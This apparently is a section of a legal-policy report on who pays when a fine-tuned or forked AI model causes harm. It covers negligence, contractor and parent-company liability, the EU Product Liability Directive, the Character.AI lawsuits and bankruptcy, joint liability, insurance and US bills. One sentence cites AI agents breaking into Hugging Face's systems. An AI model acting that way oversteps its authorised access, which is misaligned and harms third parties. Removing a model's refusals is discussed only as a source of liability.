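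The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 may have influenced other companies. Mayer Brown reports that two weeks later another developer released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. But an executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government, so the order against Anthropic may not have been the reason.

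Frequent cut-offs, like strict supervision, could push customers toward open-weight models. At the G7 summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if their government could cut off access from one day to the next. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that companies can download the leading Chinese models and run them without the risk of an American cut-off. A customer that does so can no longer be threatened with lost access, which accounted for most of the hosted customer's expected loss in the first example.

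Neither approach has much effect on a fork holder with its own copy, no reputation and little money. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would make developers of advanced systems maintain ways to shut them down (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). These shutdown methods would not reach the fork. A regulator can instead act against the companies that host the fork, list it or sell access to it. They have customers and assets to lose, so the regulator can give them a deadline to remove the fork and fine those that miss it.

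## Settling who pays when a loosely affiliated party causes harm

Sanctions can stop people from using a dangerous version of a model, but they don't compensate anyone it has already hurt. Suppose the hospital's tool writes the wrong dose into a discharge summary, a doctor signs it without noticing the error, and the patient suffers permanent kidney damage. The patient could sue the doctor, the hospital, the developer, or a contractor that helped train the model. A court would ask who made the faulty choice, who controlled that person or firm, who supplied the model, and who can pay.

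### Who made the faulty choice

Most injury claims rest on negligence. The patient has to show that somebody had a duty to take care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm. The doctor signed without checking. The hospital may have put the tool on its wards without testing how it handles doses. The developer may have sold a fine-tuning service without warning that ordinary training can weaken a model's refusals. All three can be at fault, and a court can divide the blame among them.

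The model cannot be a defendant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

According to Hacker and Holweg, European negligence law requires each party to do what is possible and reasonable given its control over the system. They cite a 2013 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew its search box was suggesting defamatory words after people's names. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to act after receiving several reports that hospital versions of its model no longer refused requests they should refuse. A developer will also struggle to blame the customer's changes if it sold the means of making them and knew what usually goes wrong.

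Who counts as a provider under the EU's AI Act also affects who pays. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the Act's duties as a guide to reasonable care. Some countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, also let people claim damages when someone breaks a law that protects them individually.

### Who controlled that party

An employer pays for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A hospital is therefore liable for harm caused by negligent work by its staff doctors, and an AI developer is liable for harm caused by negligent work by its engineers.

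Someone who hires an independent contractor usually does not pay for the contractor's negligence, because the contractor decides how to do the work. Courts look past the label in the contract to who sets the hours, provides the tools and gives the instructions. A person who rates answers full-time on a developer's platform, under its detailed guidelines, may look much like an employee. The rule for contractors also has exceptions, which vary between countries and US states:

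- The hirer chose the contractor carelessly. A developer that never checks how a labelling firm vets its staff could face this claim.
- The hirer kept control over the part of the work that went wrong and used that control carelessly.
- The work is unusually dangerous, such as blasting. A claimant might try to extend this exception to testing a model without its filters.
- The law places the duty on the hirer personally, so the hirer can hand over the work but not the responsibility.

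The last exception matters most for the hospital. In *Woodland v. Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could not delegate its duty of care, and said that such duties also protect patients. A hospital that pays a consultancy to fine-tune its model would probably still be liable to the patient for the consultancy's negligence.

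A principal can also be liable for someone it never controlled, through apparent authority. The claimant must reasonably believe that the wrongdoer acted for the principal, and that belief must come from something the principal said or did. Many American courts have applied this rule, or a similar one, to hospitals whose emergency doctors were contractors, because patients had no reason to know the doctors weren't employees. A developer that calls a fine-tuner its "certified medical partner" takes a similar risk. Meta's rule that the names of derivative models start with "Llama" is less risky, since a shared name alone would rarely persuade a reasonable person that the modifier works for Meta.

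Parent companies have stronger protection, because the law treats a subsidiary as a separate legal person with its own debts. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US government sued a parent company for the cost of cleaning up a chemical plant its subsidiary had run. The Supreme Court held that owning a subsidiary and appointing its directors does not make the parent liable. The parent pays only if it abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud, or if it ran the polluting operations itself. The Court sent the case back partly because one of the parent's managers, who held no post at the subsidiary, had played a large part in the plant's environmental affairs.

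*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, but its reasoning suggests how a court might treat an AI group. The Court said a parent may monitor its subsidiary's performance and issue general policies without becoming liable. A headquarters safety office that tests each version and approves each release looks more like the manager whose role the Court wanted examined, but those tests make its approval useful.

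English law gives a parent company less reason to avoid involvement in its subsidiaries' work. In *Vedanta Resources v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let about 1,800 Zambian villagers sue Vedanta in England over claims that its subsidiary's copper mine had polluted their water. The court found no special rule for parent companies. A parent's duty depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the relevant work. A parent that publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries may also be liable if it fails to do so.

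The Court decided only that the claim was arguable, and Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability. The ruling still matters for developers that publish safety frameworks, because a claimant will quote any promise in them to oversee every company in the group.

### Why control can discourage supervision

If controlling contractors makes a developer liable for the harm they cause, it may prefer to know little about them. Suppose a contractor with almost no assets has a 3% chance of negligently causing $100 million of harm. Supervision by the developer would cost $1 million and cut that chance to 1%. This is worth paying for because it prevents $2 million of expected harm. The table shows what the developer expects to pay under three legal rules.

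| Legal rule | Cost without supervision | Cost with supervision | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision makes the contractor's staff count as employees | $0 | $2 million | Don't supervise |
| The developer cannot delegate its duty | $3 million | $2 million | Supervise |
| The developer is liable only if it failed to supervise properly | $3 million | $1 million | Supervise |

If a court rules that supervision makes the contractor's staff the developer's employees, the developer pays for both the supervision and any harm that still occurs. This is the worst case for the developer, but courts often accept safety checks without treating the people checked as employees. Even so, a cautious lawyer who can't predict the ruling may advise the developer not to supervise the contractor.

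If the developer's duty cannot be delegated, the developer pays for a contractor's mistake whether or not it supervised the contractor, so it cannot avoid liability by staying uninvolved. But even a careful developer then pays for mistakes that no reasonable check would have caught. Liability for negligent supervision avoids that problem but requires someone to decide what proper supervision is. A court would probably look at the contract, industry practice and any government guidance, and a developer might then do only the checks that are easy to document.

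The best rule probably depends on the work. A non-delegable duty suits a few dangerous tasks the developer chooses to give to outsiders, such as testing whether an unfiltered model will help with pathogens. Liability for negligent supervision suits ordinary fine-tuning customers, whom the developer can check but does not direct. Neither rule gives the developer a reason to watch a stranger's fork, because the developer has no practical way to supervise one.

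### What the EU's new product rules add

Under product liability, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software, including AI, that reaches the market from 9 December 2026. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that the directive covers cloud services as well as installed software. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

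A language model inside a clinical tool or a chatbot is a component of that product. If a defect in the component makes the finished product defective, the makers of both are liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. If the model was sound but a hospital connected it to an outdated drug list, the model's developer has a good defence.

A firm also becomes a product's manufacturer when it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Hacker and Holweg add that the new manufacturer is not liable for a defect in a part it did not modify. That limit is workable for a car with new brakes, but fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout a model, and nobody can point to the part that produced the wrong dose. Comparing the modified model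 with the original is the nearest practical substitute for identifying that part.

Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act by substantially modifying a model should also count as a new manufacturer under the Directive, which would spare firms from working with two definitions of the same thing. The effect of this proposal depends heavily on who counts as a provider. Under the Commission's one-third compute test, almost no fine-tuners would be manufacturers, whereas Hacker and Holweg's own test would include someone who removes a model's refusals.

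A court could reach the same result through the EU's general product safety rules, which treat a change as substantial if, among other things, it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Hacker and Holweg think the AI Act's more specific definition takes priority over those rules, but the EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this.

The requirement that the change happen outside the original manufacturer's control may matter even more. Under the Directive, a change is within that control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) describes the new manufacturers as developers who make unauthorised substantial modifications. The hospital fine-tunes the model on the developer's servers with the developer's permission, so it may not become a manufacturer. The developer would remain one, and could not avoid liability by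 arguing that the defect arose after it first released the model.

Under the same wording, an open-weight licence that lets anyone modify a model might count as consent to every fork. A court could reasonably require consent to the particular change, since developers would otherwise be liable for modifications they had never seen. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product also stays within its manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. This test fits a hosted model better than a downloaded copy, which the developer may be unable to update.

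The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside a commercial activity, so someone who posts a fork as a hobby would probably be exempt. A company that builds the fork into a commercial product can still be liable for harm the product causes, and it would have nobody to recover the money from. The company therefore has a good reason to test the fork first, or to choose a model with a solvent supplier.

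The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. Only individuals can claim. A company that loses money after someone attacks it with a forked model can't claim under the Directive, and neither can a person defamed by a chatbot. They have to claim under national law, where they usually have to prove fault. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

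One private party normally cannot rely on a directive against another until national legislation implements it, and adoption is patchy. Mondaq reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, had published drafts. Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson. If a country is late, its courts should interpret existing law to fit the Directive as far as they can, but an injured patient there may get less help than one in Hungary. The UK is further behind, as its Law Commission did not propose treating software as a product until October 2026 and expects to report in late 2027.

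### Character.AI and Google

The litigation over Character.AI shows how these doctrines work when two companies have close ties but neither owns the other. Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots. Two former Google employees founded it in 2021, and in 2024 Google licensed its technology and rehired the founders, according to Global News' *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, will sell some assets to Disney for $20M*. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for the deal.

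In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The lawsuit alleged that Character.AI neither alerted her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Other families later filed similar suits.

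One of Garcia's two main arguments for holding Google liable was that it was a component supplier. Under a common American rule, a component's supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google and that Google had contributed staff, money and technology to Character.AI.

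Garcia also claimed that Google aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. This claim requires proof that Google knew about the wrongdoing and gave it substantial assistance. Garcia alleged that Google knew the dangers from its own earlier work on chatbots and still supplied the cloud computing that Character.AI needed.

Google denied responsibility. In a statement quoted in News' *Families sue AI firm after children's suicides* (2025), it said that it and Character.AI were completely separate companies and that it had played no role in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

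In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead, including the component and assistance claims against Google. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas in its chatbots' messages, and declined at that stage to treat the messages as protected speech. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Conway therefore decided that Google could be liable if Garcia proved her allegations, but did not find that Google had done anything wrong.

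In early 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including Garcia's, so no court will now decide that in her case. A settlement is not an admission or a finding, and the ruling does not bind other courts. Still, the ruling gives developers some idea of what to avoid. Licensing a model without further involvement is legally safer than lending engineers to a partner after one's own staff have warned about the product. But a supplier that stays uninvolved to protect itself also loses the chance to fix the product, so the component rule creates the same bad incentive as the rules on contractors.

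Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, estimating its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and staff. It had reached preliminary settlements with five families, while state governments were still negotiating their own claims.

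Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to the court's approval. If both deals close, they will bring in about $52 million, but lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy will be paid first. Ordinary creditors, including most injury claimants, share what remains. If $30 million were left for $90 million of claims, a family with a $6 million claim would get $2 million, though insurance might add to that.

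The bankruptcy also pauses lawsuits against Character.AI, and a buyer in such a sale can usually take the business free of most old claims. Google doesn't automatically get the same protection. In the 2024 Purdue Pharma case, the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot release parties other than the bankrupt company from claims unless the claimants consent. Families who have not settled can still pursue Google, but they must prove that Google itself is liable, and some states would limit their damages to Google's share of the fault. Florida, where Garcia sued, largely abolished joint liability in negligence and product cases in 2006.

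### When the party at fault has no money

Suppose a fine-tuned model causes $100 million of harm. A court assigns 70% of the fault to the fine-tuner, which has only $2 million, and 30% to the developer, which can pay any amount. With separate liability, each party owes only its share. The developer pays $30 million, the fine-tuner pays its $2 million, and the victims recover $32 million.

With joint liability, the victims can collect the whole sum from either party. The fine-tuner pays $2 million and the developer pays the other $98 million. The developer can ask the fine-tuner for the $68 million it paid beyond its own share, but the fine-tuner can't pay it.

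In most negligence cases, California compromises by making defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but separately liable for pain and suffering. The table assumes that $40 million of the harm is economic and adds the other arrangements that a legislature or developer might use.

| Arrangement | Developer pays | Fine-tuner or its insurer pays | Victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|
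| Separate liability | $30 million | $2 million | $32 million |
| Joint liability for economic losses only | $58 million | $2 million | $60 million |
| Full joint liability | $98 million | $2 million | $100 million |
| Separate liability, and the fine-tuner has $25 million of insurance | $30 million | $27 million | $57 million |
| Separate liability, and the fine-tuner indemnifies the developer | $30 million | $2 million | $32 million |

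The rule also affects who takes precautions. Suppose a $200,000 test would cut the chance of this harm from 1% to 0.5%. The test is worth running because it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. But the fine-tuner can't lose more than $2 million, so the test would reduce its expected loss by only $10,000. Under separate liability, the test would reduce the developer's expected loss by $150,000, which is less than the test costs. Under joint liability, the reduction would be $490,000, so the developer would have a good reason to run the test or insist on it.

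Joint liability is harsh on a developer that was only slightly at fault. The developer would owe the same $98 million even if the court had put its share of the fault at 1%. A developer facing that risk might refuse small customers or stop publishing weights. A legislature could limit joint liability to developers above a minimum share of fault, or to harms that a developer could have prevented by testing.

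#### Insurance and indemnities

Compulsory insurance covers damages that a small fine-tuner can't pay, without making the developer pay the fine-tuner's share. If the chance of the $100 million accident is 0.2% a year, covering the missing $68 million costs an insurer an average of $136,000 a year, before its expenses and profit. At 2%, the cost is $1.36 million a year, and a premium that high would put a firm with $2 million out of business.

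Insurers have little history to help them tell these two cases apart. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a fine-tuner's general business policy may not cover the harm. Policies also normally exclude harm that the policyholder causes deliberately. A host can still ask for proof of insurance before it lets a customer fine-tune a powerful model, but nobody can ask this of an anonymous person who downloads the weights.

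An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Developers often ask customers for one, but in the example it is nearly worthless because the fine-tuner has already spent its $2 million on the victims, and the developer still pays its full $30 million. An indemnity from the developer to the hospital is worth much more, because the developer can afford to honour it. The developer might reasonably offer that protection only to customers who pass its safety tests and leave its filters on.

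Indemnities can also defeat a rule that puts the cost on the developer. If a large customer has promised to reimburse the developer, the developer has less reason to improve the model. A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and void contracts that force others to indemnify them. Voiding these contracts seems sensible for flaws in the original model, but it could be unfair where a rich customer knowingly removed a safeguard.

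#### Proposals in the United States

The SAFE AI Act would have the most ambitious liability rule of the three frontier AI bills before Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stricter rules.

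Such a rule fits the case of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, and under this rule it would not have to show which engineer made a mistake. The rule fits a modified model less well. If a criminal removes a model's refusals and uses it to attack a company, the criminal intended the attack but the developer did not. The developer's liability under the rule would then depend on whose intention counts and whether the altered version is still the developer's model. In the worked example, victims could recover the full $100 million if the rule covered fine-tuned versions, but might otherwise have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

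Other American proposals deal with modifiers more directly:

- The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would make a company that deploys an AI system liable for unauthorised substantial modifications. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that a deployer with no independent liability could leave the case if the developer is solvent and within the court's reach.
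- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would treat deployers who substantially modify a product as developers. Both would be jointly liable if both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).
- A separate product liability bill drafted by the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has substantially altered the model. It would also authorise joint liability along the supply chain.

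If a court read the exception in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill as releasing the developer completely, the victims in the worked example would recover only the fine-tuner's $2 million, unless they could still prove the developer negligent. Blackburn's joint liability would protect them better. The AI LEAD Act protects claimants by keeping the deployer in the case when the developer is bankrupt or out of reach.

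### When nobody can show where the model came from

All of these rules depend on the claimant being able to connect the harm to somebody's work. Hacker and Holweg's proposed comparison of the original and modified versions can supply that connection. In the earlier test, the original model mishandled 20 of 1,000 requests and the hospital's version mishandled 90, so about 70 of the 90 failures, or 78%, come from the modification. That is enough in an ordinary American civil case, where the claimant has to show that a cause is more likely than not. If the original had mishandled 50 requests, the modification would account for only 40 of the 90 failures, or 44%, and the patient could not prove from those figures alone that fine-tuning caused the wrong dose.

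Without lineage records, nobody knows which original to compare a fork with. Suppose a clinic's software runs on a fork, and any one of three earlier modifiers could have removed the safeguard that would have prevented a patient's injury. If each is equally likely to have removed it, the chance that any particular one did is only 33%. A patient who must prove that a modifier was more likely than not responsible would therefore lose against all three, even though one of them did it.

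American courts have sometimes relaxed this rule. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. But both hunters had been careless and both were in court, whereas two of the three modifiers may have done nothing wrong and one may be anonymous. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had been harmed by a drug that many companies made, and the same court let her recover damages from them in proportion to their market shares. That worked because the companies all used the same formula. Forks differ from one another, and the patient needs to trace the harm to those differences.

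The EU's new rules help a claimant who can name a defendant. WH Partners' *Defective By Design* (2026) explains that once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, and that the court presumes the product was defective if the defendant refuses. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But a court can order a company to disclose only evidence it has, so the rule may reward a modifier for not recording which model it started from, unless another law requires that record.

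Hacker and Holweg's proposed presumption against developers that deposit no reference copy would reduce that reward, though they think it would need new legislation. A similar presumption could apply to companies that sell modified models without recording the source. It would do little against the stranger but would give a company that builds on the stranger's fork a reason to ask where the fork came from.

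Claims under the Directive can generally arise for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years for some injuries that take time to appear. Keeping one copy of the 400-gigabyte model in the worked example as evidence for ten years would cost only about $960, assuming storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month.
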